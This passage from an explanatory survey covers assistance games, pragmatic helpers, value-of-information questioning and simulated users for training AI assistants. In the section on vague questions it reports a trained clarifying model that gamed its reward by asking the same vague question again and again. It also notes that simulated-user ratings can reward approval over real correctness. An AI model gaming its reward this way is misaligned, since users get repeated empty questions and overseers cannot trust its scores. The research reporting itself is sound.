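| Real players | – | 25% | 95% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89, using natural logarithms, means the model typically assigned a probability of about 0.15 to the player's next action. The probability was about one in a thousand for the AlphaZero model and about five in a million for the PPO model.

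The PPO model scored worse than a model that spread its probability evenly over 20,000 actions, which would score about 9.9. This happened because the PPO model put almost all its probability on actions that players didn't take. A softmax model with β fitted to the recordings could not have done this badly, since setting β to 0 gives an even spread. So the result counts against this model's confidence more than against softmax choice in general.

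But fitting β would not solve the whole problem, because many actions can have equal utility. If 50 blocks are missing and all are within reach, each is worth the same, and a utility maximiser has no reason to place one before another. People seem to choose the order by habit. When the best imitation model was not given the player's previous action, its cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.40. Without a memory of the session, it rose to 2.13. Both results are also evidence against the usual assumption that a user's next action depends only on the goal and the current state.

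Imitators have the opposite weakness. They predict single actions well, but when they build a house alone, small errors accumulate and they finish much less of it than people do. Adding planning keeps these errors from accumulating, but the designer has to decide how much to add. With more planning, the combined model built faster than people but predicted them less well. With less, it predicted slightly better but built too slowly.

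Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one helper with each human model and tested every helper with all eight models. Helpers trained with the combined models generally did best, and those trained with the two reward maximisers did worst. The test somewhat favours the combined models, because six of the eight test partners learned from the same five people.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues found something similar in 2019, when they trained agents to play the cooking game Overcooked with copies of themselves. The agents did very well with their copies. But when paired with a model that imitated human play, they did worse than agents trained to play with that model. The pattern with real people was similar but weaker. An agent trained only with an expert partner learns plans that depend on expert play, and these plans fail when a person plays differently.

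The two studies suggest that utility maximisation describes people's goals better than it predicts their next action. That fits the naive utility calculus, which describes how people interpret one another rather than how they act. A designer with no data can still start from utility maximisation. Fern and colleagues' helper begins by assuming that the user is close to rational, and revises this assumption as it observes the user. Even a few recordings seem to help a lot, since a model based on 18 sessions beat both reward maximisers by a wide margin.

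### AssistanceZero with real players

For the final test, Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero with the combined model based on all the sessions. They compared it with a helper whose training resembled the first stages of a language model's. That helper first learned to predict a simulated user's actions without seeing the blueprint, then learned to imitate the experienced player from the recordings through supervised fine-tuning. With the simulated user, this helper built about 3% of the house and saved 4 of the user's 245 actions, while AssistanceZero built 26% and saved 66.

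Sixteen people then built one house five times each: once for practice, and then in varying order alone, with each of the two AI helpers and with an experienced human player. They could see the blueprint and their helpers could not. They were not told which helper they had. Their average ratings for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Helper | Rating |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.7 |
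| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Experienced human player | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. Nobody programmed this behaviour. Removing a block takes effort, so it is strong evidence about the blueprint, and the goal head applies that evidence to the whole wall.

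The comparison is weaker evidence about the usual way of training assistants than the ratings suggest. The fine-tuned helper had only nine sessions of human help to imitate, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a helper on human ratings, because raters would struggle to judge single actions such as stepping left instead of up. The claimed advantage over training on human ratings is therefore an argument that this experiment did not test.

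The players also had unusually clear goals, because they could see a blueprint of what to build and check what was missing. Many users work out what they want as they go along, and *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) warns that methods which assume nearly optimal choices can fail with such users. The game also gave players little chance to hold false beliefs, so AssistanceZero's success shows that it can infer goals, but not that it could tell when Ana had missed the swap.

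### From houses to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined how to train language models this way. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, perhaps after fine-tuning on real conversations, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests the code must pass, including some the user never sees.

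Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) have since done something very close to this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used a language model to extract the user's intent from each conversation in a large set of real ones. They gave the intent to a simulated user, while the assistant, a small model with three billion parameters, saw only the messages. Two judges who knew the intent scored each conversation after up to five exchanges, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to score higher.

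The versions of the assistant differed only in the simulated user they were trained with. One simulated user was a language model told to act like a person, which tends to produce cooperative, well-organised messages. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one in 51% of comparisons, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned model in 58%.

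As in the Minecraft result, a simulated user based on real behaviour makes a better training partner than an idealised one. Using a larger language model improved the fine-tuned user but did not make role-playing more useful. On a separate set of real tasks, the gains were largest in creative writing and editing, where success depends on what the individual user wants. In mathematics and programming, the choice of simulated user made no significant difference.

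Suh and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, with no goal head or tree search. This probably worked where PPO had failed because their assistant could already hold a conversation and had to plan for five replies instead of 1,500 steps. They compared simulated users with one another but did not include an assistant trained on human ratings, so their study also leaves the main claim for assistance games untested.

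The simulated users could be much better. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) counts a simulated conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the intended task, ends properly and could pass for a real user's. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned user met this standard 14.1% of the time, often failing because it strayed from the task. Gul and colleagues rewarded their own simulated user both for staying on task and for evading a program that detects simulated users, and 46.2% of its conversations were valid.

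Training with a simulated user can also end up rewarding approval. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users to privately rate each of the assistant's replies, and used these ratings as the reward. This worked about as well as using separate judges and cut computation by more than half. But the simulated users consider only what a real user could notice, so a bug in the assistant's code that a real user would overlook won't lower the rating, even though a hidden test would catch it.

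Other projects use parts of this approach. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), an assistant learns when to ask questions by practising with a simulated user whose intent it cannot see. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025) replaces the fixed list of goals with goals that a language model proposes in words during the conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines an assistance game for conversations and assumes a fixed model of the human, which turns the game into a POMDP. Because existing methods for solving assistance games cannot handle goals and messages in natural language, its assistant plans one step ahead during the conversation, without any training.

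An assistant can also help someone without inferring their goal. The assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) learns to write the predictable parts of a text or program and leave the real decisions to the user. It aims to bring people quickly to a point where they have many options. In Ana's kitchen, a helper like this might open both cupboards, which would show her where the coffee is without the helper working out that she wanted it.

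## Reading a user's actions as deliberate signals

In an assistance game, a user's action can both bring her goal closer and show the helper what the goal is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, because of this second effect, the best actions for a user working alone are not always the best when she has a helper.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) gives an example from cooking. A person wants either a sandwich, made of bread and meat, or a soup, which also needs tomatoes. The helper starts with the meat. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, any ingredient she could usefully prepare might also go into the soup, so she does nothing for a turn. The helper concludes that she wants a sandwich, because otherwise she would have started on the tomatoes.

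This works only if each player has the right expectations of the other. A literal user chooses actions only for their effect on the task, while a pedagogic user also considers what the helper will infer from them. A literal helper assumes that its user is literal, which is the normal assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, so it would treat the missed turn as a slip. A pragmatic helper assumes that its user is pedagogic, so it reads her actions as signals.

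The word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) compare such signals to a friend's remark that she ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator. The remark would be true even if she had eaten all of it, but you conclude that some is left, because otherwise she would have said "all".

### How people act when they want to be understood

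People do change their behaviour in this way. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026, first presented in 2016) asked 59 people to move around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right goal, while others had to show a partner which one it was. For two of the goals, one route made the destination clearer. Those showing a partner took it in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the rest.

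In a second experiment, the grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either harmless or lost the player 2 points. People who only had to reach the goal took efficient routes. People who were teaching by demonstration made detours over the harmless colours, and sometimes walked back and forth between them. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not model teaching, learned the rewards more accurately from the second group. So even a helper that interprets actions literally can learn more from a user who is teaching.

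Ho, Littman and colleagues later showed recordings of this kind to other people (*Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*). These observers learned more when the person in the recording had meant to teach, and also when the researchers told them the recording was meant to teach.

### A limit on what a literal helper can learn

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a small building task to show how a literal helper can get stuck. A user and a helper are building a four-block shape and have already stacked two blocks. The user wants either a low shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall L, which needs one at the side and one on top. The user places the third block and the helper places the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

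Suppose she wants the low shape, to which the helper gives a prior probability of b. She puts her block at the side. The literal helper reasons that a perfectly rational user would always do this if she wanted the low shape, and would do it half the time if she wanted the L, since either block could then come first. Bayes' rule gives its new probability for the low shape:

b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × 0.5) = 2b / (1 + b)

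If b is 0.2, the result is 0.33. The helper needs more than 0.5 to add a second block at the side, so it puts its block on top and completes the L. If she had started with the top instead, the helper would have put its block at the side, which also makes an L, so no move of hers can get her the low shape.

The formula already assumes perfect rationality, so assuming she is more rational does not help. A lower β would make her choice even weaker evidence. She is stuck whenever b is below one third.

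The limit exists because a block at the side is a best move for both goals. In general, suppose that k actions are optimal for the true goal, and that all of them are among the m actions that are optimal for the other goal. The helper's probability for the true goal then cannot exceed:

mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

If the two sets are the same, the helper learns nothing. If the other goal had five equally good first moves instead of two, someone with that goal would be less likely to choose a block at the side, and the limit would rise from 0.33 to 0.56.

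### How another round of reasoning removes the limit

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the limit with a chain of four models. The last model is the real helper, and the other three are part of its calculation. Here aᵤ is the user's action, aₕ is the helper's reply and θ is the goal.

- **H0, a literal user,** acts as if she were alone. Q₀ is the value of an action to someone who has to finish the job by herself:
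  P(aᵤ | θ) ∝ exp(βᵤ × Q₀(aᵤ; θ))
- **R1, a literal helper,** uses H0 and Bayes' rule to get a new belief b₁. Q is the value of the two actions together, assuming that both players know the goal from then on:
  P(aₕ | aᵤ) ∝ exp(βₕ × Σ b₁(θ) × Q(aᵤ, aₕ; θ))
- **H2, a pedagogic user,** values each action by the replies it would get from R1, and makes a softmax choice:
  Q₂(aᵤ; θ) = Σ P(aₕ | aᵤ) × Q(aᵤ, aₕ; θ)
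  P(aᵤ | θ) ∝ exp(βᵤ × Q₂(aᵤ; θ))
- **R3, the pragmatic helper,** applies Bayes' rule with H2's probabilities, and then gives the reply with the highest expected value.

Take b = 0.2 and βₕ = 1, and let R1 assume a perfectly rational user. After a block at the side, R1 gives the low shape a probability of 0.33. For R1, a second block at the side is then worth 0.67 and a block on top 1.33, so it replies at the side with probability 0.34. After a block on top, it is sure that she wants the L, and it replies at the side with probability 0.88. H2 therefore values her two options as follows:

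| She wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

If she wants the L, H0 has no preference between the two moves, but H2 prefers the top because it makes R1 certain of her goal. A perfectly rational H2 puts a block at the side only if she wants the low shape, so when R3 sees a block there, it becomes certain of that goal and adds the second block.

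R3's inferences are less certain when the user is less rational. When she puts a block at the side, R3 gives the low shape a probability of 0.31 if βᵤ is 1, 0.71 if βᵤ is 5 and 0.95 if βᵤ is 10. R3 does no better than the literal helper when βᵤ is 1.

The result also depends on R1 making occasional mistakes. If R1 always gave its best reply, both of the user's moves would lead to an L, and she would have no reason to prefer either. As βₕ grows, the preference shrinks exponentially. At βₕ = 10, a user who wants the L gains only about 0.0025 by choosing the top, a difference that a perfectly rational user would act on but a real one would hardly notice.

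### What the proof requires

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that H2 and R3 are an optimal pair, so that further rounds of reasoning are unnecessary, under these conditions:

- Every goal has its own signal, meaning that no action is best for H2 under two different goals.
- Signalling is free. After the signal, the pair can still earn as much as if the helper had known the goal from the start.
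- Both players know the probabilities that the helper starts with, and the helper sees the user's action before it replies.
- Both β values grow without limit.

The block task meets the second condition because a user who wants the L loses nothing by starting with the top. The cooking example would not meet it if the missed turn delayed the meal.

Their algorithm checks whether the first two conditions hold and, if they do, lists which actions signal which goals. If two goals share a signal, it returns no solution. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has, which is far less than planning in a general assistance game requires.

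Players also need to agree on what the signals mean. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, imagine a user who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for the red object works if both players expect it. The chain of four models settles on one convention by starting from what someone would do alone, which is sensible, but real users may start from something else.

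Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated both helpers' beliefs in the block task for a range of priors and β values. The literal helper's confidence levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic helper's approached 1 as βᵤ increased. The calculations agree with the theory, but they involved no human participants, so they cannot show whether people send these signals.

### When the user is not signalling

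A pragmatic helper can read too much into the actions of a user who is just getting on with the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this mistake costs at least as much as the opposite one. If U is the average payoff of a user and a helper, then in any game where both receive the same payoff:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

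The proof has one step for each inequality. First, the pragmatic helper is the best response to a pedagogic user. Second, a pedagogic user does at least as well with a literal helper as a literal user does, because Milli and Dragan define her as someone who has improved her behaviour for that helper. Third, the literal helper is the best response to a literal user.

The block task shows the size of the difference. With b = 0.2 and perfectly rational users, the pairs build the right shape this often:

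| Helper | Literal user | Pedagogic user |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic | 60% | 100% |

The literal helper always ends up with an L, which is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic helper fails when a literal user who wants the L happens to start at the side, so it does better than the literal helper overall only if more than half of users are pedagogic. If the low shape had a prior of 0.05, nearly nine in ten users would have to be pedagogic.

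Milli and Dragan also tested both helpers on the recordings from the coloured-tile experiment. As expected, the pragmatic helper did worse than the literal helper with people who were only doing the task. More surprisingly, it did no better with people who were trying to teach; its accuracy was slightly lower, but not significantly.

Part of the reason is that people differ. Of those who were trying to teach, 70% fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. But when Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture of users, the pragmatic helper was still right 90% of the time and beat the literal helper. So real people must have differed from the model in other ways too.

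A mixture of the two models predicted people's actions much better, but did not help the pragmatic helper infer the rewards. Milli and Dragan prove that better prediction can make inference worse. In their numerical example, a model that matches behaviour exactly gives worse guesses about the goal than an inaccurate model, because the helper starts with the wrong probabilities for the goals and the inaccurate model's error cancels out that mistake.

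### Control over the helper

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic helper responds more to what its user does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, and so gives her more control. This is true in the block task, where she gets an L whatever she does with the literal helper but can get either shape with the pragmatic one. They call the pragmatic helper corrigible, meaning that the user can correct it whatever it believed at the start.

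However, Milli and Dragan measure how well users do on average, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider what a user could achieve if she knew which action to take. A user who wants the L and starts at the side gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic helper, and her extra control is no use until she learns how it interprets a block at the side. She might learn this from a single mistake. The tile recordings cannot settle the matter because the people recorded never saw how a helper reacted to them.

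The closest test with real users is a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, in which 12 people cooked with a pragmatic and a literal virtual helper. Across all tasks, the pragmatic helper's advantage was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). It was clear when there were five possible recipes, and absent with two to four. Ten of the 12 preferred the pragmatic helper. But the researchers had told them which helper treated their actions as teaching, so the study doesn't show that people would work this out for themselves. Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both helpers, which suggests that some people signal regardless of which helper they have.

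The reply therefore holds for what users can do in games that meet the proof's conditions. It is still unknown whether users would actually get what they want more often.

A helper could learn which kind of user it has instead of making either assumption. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models do this when following spoken-style instructions for building with blocks. Two simulated speakers, Pia and Lisa, sometimes leave out a colour or a number. Pia does so only when the missing detail matches the previous structure, so her omissions are informative. Lisa's omissions fit that pattern in only four of 12 cases.

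The builder earned 10 points for a correct structure, and lost 10 for a wrong one and 5 for each question. Relying on the pattern therefore earns 10 points with Pia but loses 3.3 on average with Lisa, while asking and then building correctly earns 5 with either. A good builder should question Lisa and trust Pia. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5 on average. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 and Gemini had reported clearly lower confidence when Lisa left something out, so they could detect the difference between the speakers, but this did not lead them to ask her more questions. Newer models have since replaced all three. In a similar task, people who asked any questions did so in 37% of trials with Lisa and 28% with Pia, even though they got no answers.

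## Deciding whether to ask or to act

Ana is walking to the left cupboard. A helper that allows for the possibility that she missed the swap assigns a probability of 0.80 to her wanting coffee. It could fetch the coffee straight away, with a one-in-five chance of being wrong, or interrupt her to ask.

### Value of information

The drink Ana wants is worth 2 to her, so fetching coffee has an expected utility of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If the helper asks first and she answers truthfully, it always fetches the right drink, which is worth 2. Her answer is therefore worth 0.4, and the helper should ask only if the effort and annoyance of being asked reduce her utility by less than 0.4.

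The value of information is this expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. For a question q:

VoI(q) = Σ P(answer | q) × EU(best action after that answer) − EU(best action now)

To calculate the value of a user's reply, the helper has to predict what the user might say and what it would do after each reply. The value is zero if the helper would do the same thing whatever the user said. It cannot be negative as long as the helper interprets the replies correctly, because the helper could always ignore them.

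A simpler rule is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 90%, but this ignores what is at stake. If the right drink were worth 20 to Ana, the same doubt would make the question worth 4, but if the drink were worth 0.2, the question would be worth only 0.04. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. Deciding by value of information needed no tuning and matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

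The value of a question also depends on what the user believes. Suppose the helper asks Ana whether she wants what is in the left cupboard. She will say yes if she wants coffee and missed the swap (probability 0.79) or wants tea and noticed it (0.09). The helper should therefore fetch coffee if she says yes and tea if she says no. It will be right whenever she missed the swap, which has probability 0.79 + 0.11 = 0.90. The question is then worth 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, half as much as asking which drink she wants. A helper that assumed she knew about the swap would take "yes" to mean tea.

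The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research on how long people take to recover from badly timed interruptions. In the kitchen, the helper could also wait to see whether Ana turns back at the left cupboard, which would spare her the question but mean a wasted walk.

### Information gain

Many systems choose questions by information gain instead. This is the expected fall in the entropy H of the helper's belief:

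IG(q) = H(belief now) − Σ P(answer | q) × H(belief after that answer)

Asking Ana whether she wants tea or coffee removes 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the helper also thinks she is equally likely to have her drink in the kitchen or the garden. Asking about that removes 1 bit, so a helper that maximises information gain would ask that instead. But asking has no expected benefit, because Ana will carry the cup herself and her answer would not change what the helper does.

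Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that value of information becomes information gain if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the helper gave to the user's true intent. Choosing questions by information gain therefore amounts to assuming that the user benefits only from the helper being certain.

### When the user can correct a mistake

The threshold of 0.4 applies when the helper has only one chance. Suppose Ana can say "no, tea" and have the helper go back, and that speaking up and waiting lower her utility by 0.5. Fetching coffee immediately is now worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.9, so asking first is worthwhile only if it lowers utility by less than 0.1.

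A question always takes up the user's time, but a correction is needed only when the helper guesses wrong. Guessing first is therefore often the better policy for drinks, but it is a bad policy for deleting files, where a correction cannot undo the mistake.

### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), applies this reasoning to conversations. It uses a language model for each step:

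1. Write several sentences, each describing something the user might mean.
2. Rate from 0 to 10 how well each sentence fits the conversation, and divide by the total so that the weights sum to 1. Ratings of 8 for "she wants coffee" and 2 for "she wants tea" would give weights of 0.8 and 0.2.
3. Draft a response, rate how well it would serve each possible intent, and take the weighted average. This is the value of acting now. If the user can make corrections, add the expected value of a second attempt after a simulated correction.
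4. Propose several questions. For each question and each intent, write the answer that a user with that intent would give, update the weights, draft a new response and rate it. The weighted average, minus the cost of the exchange, is the value of asking.
5. Ask the best question if its value is higher than the value of acting. Otherwise act. After a reply, start again.

Steps 1 and 2 are a rough substitute for Bayes' rule, which would need a probability for everything a user might say. If the ratings are too even, REVOIR will overestimate its uncertainty and ask too many questions. It also looks only one question ahead, so it undervalues a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one.

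### Results on household planning

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a text simulation in which a helper makes breakfast for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. Each range covers two groups of simulated users, one whose preferences were available as training data or examples and one made up of new users.

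| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask questions | 43–44% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 50–52% | 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of users' preferences | 56–59% | 2 |
| Knows the preferences in advance | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied more preferences than the fine-tuned policy and asked roughly a fifth as many questions, even though it had to ask them all before it started cooking. The other methods could ask at any time.

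The value-of-information calculation explains only part of these results. These figures come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version, which gives weights to complete lists of preferences, satisfied only 33–36% of preferences without examples. This was no better than an ordinary language-model agent, which reached 36–37% with about the same number of questions. The calculation therefore helped only when the beliefs it used were good enough. The lead over the method that always asks also depends on the examples, which that method did not have.

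### Results on ambiguous questions

The other test used ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?", where the title could mean the 1947 film or a remake. A simulated user knew the intended meaning, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. REVOIR and a variant that maximises information gain both used their most lenient settings for long messages.

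| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions + corrections, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.55 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.56 |
| Information gain | 9.1 | 0.54 | 8.5 + 1.7 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary agent | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.57 |

The scores are very close, and answering without asking any questions scored 0.49. The clearer result is that REVOIR asked less than half as many questions once the user could correct it, as we would expect from the kitchen example. The number of questions hardly changed for the information-gain variant, because its objective does not include how easy a mistake is to fix. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also gave better answers than the ordinary agents.

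Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ordinary GPT-5.4-mini agents at five levels of reasoning effort and found that the agents asked less as effort rose, and very little above the "low" setting. Their answers improved only slightly and not consistently. The researchers suggest that the agents used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to one interpretation, not to check whether that interpretation was right.

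Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided choosing between asking and acting by answering for several interpretations at once. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. With more reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions. This is partly because the scoring did not penalise long answers. But covering several possibilities is sometimes sensible. Ana's helper could bring both drinks, and should do so if wasting one is less bad than asking her which she wants.

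### Training a model to ask

REVOIR makes many calls to a language model before each message. Reinforcement learning can move that work into training, so the model learns to ask useful questions directly. The designer then has to find a way to reward good questions.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. Its reward was

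(log P(true goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(true goal | conversation)) / length of the goal

where the probabilities are the model's own. In one conversation about exchanging shoes, asking how the customer wanted to pay earned 0.65, because the reply revealed a gift card that was part of the goal. Asking the customer to confirm the size and colour again earned −0.05. Saying nothing earns 0, so the model also learns when to keep quiet. This is a form of information gain, but it is less likely to reward idle questions, since the goal contains mainly what the task requires.

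Across five agents, the trained model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0%. The trained model's gains were modest partly because an agent could know the goal and still fail. One agent completed only 18% of its tasks even when the customer explained everything at the start.

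Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use separate rewards for how and when to ask. A question gets a higher reward if the reply makes the correct answer more probable according to a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. The model also gains 0.3 for asking about a request labelled as ambiguous, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one.

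On questions about financial tables, their trained model asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. An untrained model that could choose whether to ask did worse than chance, asking on about 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly six in ten of the trained model's questions would be about clear requests. A fixed penalty of 0.3 also treats all mistakes alike, whereas value of information depends on how much each mistake matters.

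### Vague questions and cooperative simulated users

All these systems learned from simulated users, and Deng and colleagues describe how that can go wrong. Their first simulated customer was a language model instructed to reveal its goal gradually. When the clarifying model asked whether the customer had anything to add, the simulated customer revealed the next part of the goal. This earned a high reward, so the clarifying model learned to ask the same vague question repeatedly.

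During training, Deng and colleagues replaced the cooperative customer with a stricter one, which answers vague questions with "No, that's all" and gives details only when asked specific ones. They still used the cooperative customer for the final tests, so the results do not show how well the trained model would do with less forthcoming people.

### A study with real participants

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav, Cherep and colleagues, October 2026) goes further by testing a trained assistant with people. The assistant asks questions before writing a description for an image generator. To train it, Pranav and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user knew the full description but had instructions to answer only what the assistant asked. The reward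 was the share of hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final description.

When the assistant could ask as many questions as there were hidden details, training raised the share of details it recovered from 28% to 78%. When it could not ask anything, it recovered about 14% with or without training, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it usually stopped too soon and recovered fewer details. It is unsurprising that it had not learned when to stop, since it did not control the number of questions during training.

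In the study, 76 people each saw six photographs and tried to recreate them by writing a request and answering questions for as long as they liked. Half the rounds used the trained assistant and half the untrained one.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity of the image to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
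| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

Both gains are small, since the similarity measure has a maximum of 1, but the trained assistant's gain was nearly twice as large. The trained assistant also saved time, although people had to read and write more. Training limited the number of questions but not their length, which created an incentive for longer questions. The number of questions can therefore be a poor measure of the effort required from the user.

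Pranav and colleagues suggest that people stopped earlier because they felt they had already conveyed what mattered. The longer questions may also have tired them. Because the participants chose when to stop, the study tests how the assistant asks but not whether it can tell when a question is worthwhile. Participants could also look at the photograph whenever they needed an answer, whereas real users with half-formed wishes have nothing similar to consult.

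### How realistic the simulated user has to be

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people playing customers with 31 simulated customers on the customer-service tasks that Deng and colleagues used. The simulated customers tended to be more polite, to give more information at the start and to complain less when something went wrong. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

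These differences can make asking a question seem more or less valuable than it is. A simulated user that volunteers every detail at the start makes questions look unnecessary, while one that gives a full answer to a vague question makes asking look too rewarding. Changing the simulator's instructions may not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulated user to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell.

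Even so, Pranav and colleagues' assistant improved with real people after training with a prompted language model, while Suh and colleagues found no improvement from training with a role-playing one. This may be because the tasks differed. Pranav and colleagues' simulated user only had to answer questions about a fixed description, much as the participants answered questions about a photograph. Suh and colleagues' simulated users had to hold a whole conversation, so they could differ from people in many more ways. Suh and colleagues also found that assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse with a simulated user based on real messages. Testing an assistant with a simulated user it was not trained with is therefore a cheap way to find some problems before recruiting people.

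REVOIR needs no training, but it relies on a simulated user to predict replies. Suppose Ana is distracted and answers "whatever you think" half the time. The answer to which drink she wants then raises her expected utility by 0.2 instead of 0.4. If being asked lowers her utility by 0.3, a helper whose simulated user always answers clearly will ask, and leave her 0.1 worse off on average than if it had fetched the coffee without asking.

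Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a similar test with a simulated user who dismissed a fifth of the questions, which REVOIR's predictions did not allow for. REVOIR still gave the best answers of the methods compared when the first answer was final. The researchers also asked people to read finished conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where it had rejected the answer. Real users may therefore correct a helper less often than REVOIR's tests assume, and sometimes accept an answer to a question they did not mean to ask.

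## How human mindreading differs from the three formalisms

A housemate who sees Ana walk to the left cupboard will also form an opinion about what she wants. The formalisms could accurately describe how Ana chooses her actions but not how the housemate interprets them, or the reverse. For example, reward-maximising models predicted Minecraft players' next actions very badly, but they might still describe how an onlooker would interpret those players.

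A helper needs a model of Ana's choices to predict what she will do. Ana also watches the helper, so it needs a model of human mindreading to predict what she will think of it.

### What a close fit can show

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a mental ability, and two of them matter here. The computational level describes the problem a person solves and what counts as a right answer, while the algorithmic level describes the steps the person takes. A shop assistant doing mental arithmetic and a till working in binary can reach the same total by different steps.

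Researchers mostly offer inverse planning as a computational account, so a close match with people's judgements does not show that people run the calculation. This is especially true of average judgements, which the food-truck experiments used. Suppose a hundred people watch Ana. Eighty are certain she wants coffee, because she is heading for its old place, and twenty are certain she wants tea, because tea is in that cupboard now. Their average confidence in "coffee" is 0.80, the same figure the helper calculated with Bayes' rule, although none of them weighed any probabilities.

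Mistakes, delays and the effects of distraction reveal more about the steps involved in human mindreading. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018) point out in *The division of labor in communication* that a purely computational account has difficulty explaining why people consider another person's perspective less when they are busy or in a hurry.

### Listeners who ignore what the speaker can see

The best-known mistakes come from an experiment that Keysar, Lin and Barr published in 2003. An adult listener and a "director" sat on opposite sides of a grid of objects, and the director asked the listener to move some of them. Covers on a few compartments blocked only the director's view. When she said "move the tape", she meant a cassette, but the listener could also see a roll of sticky tape that was hidden from the director.

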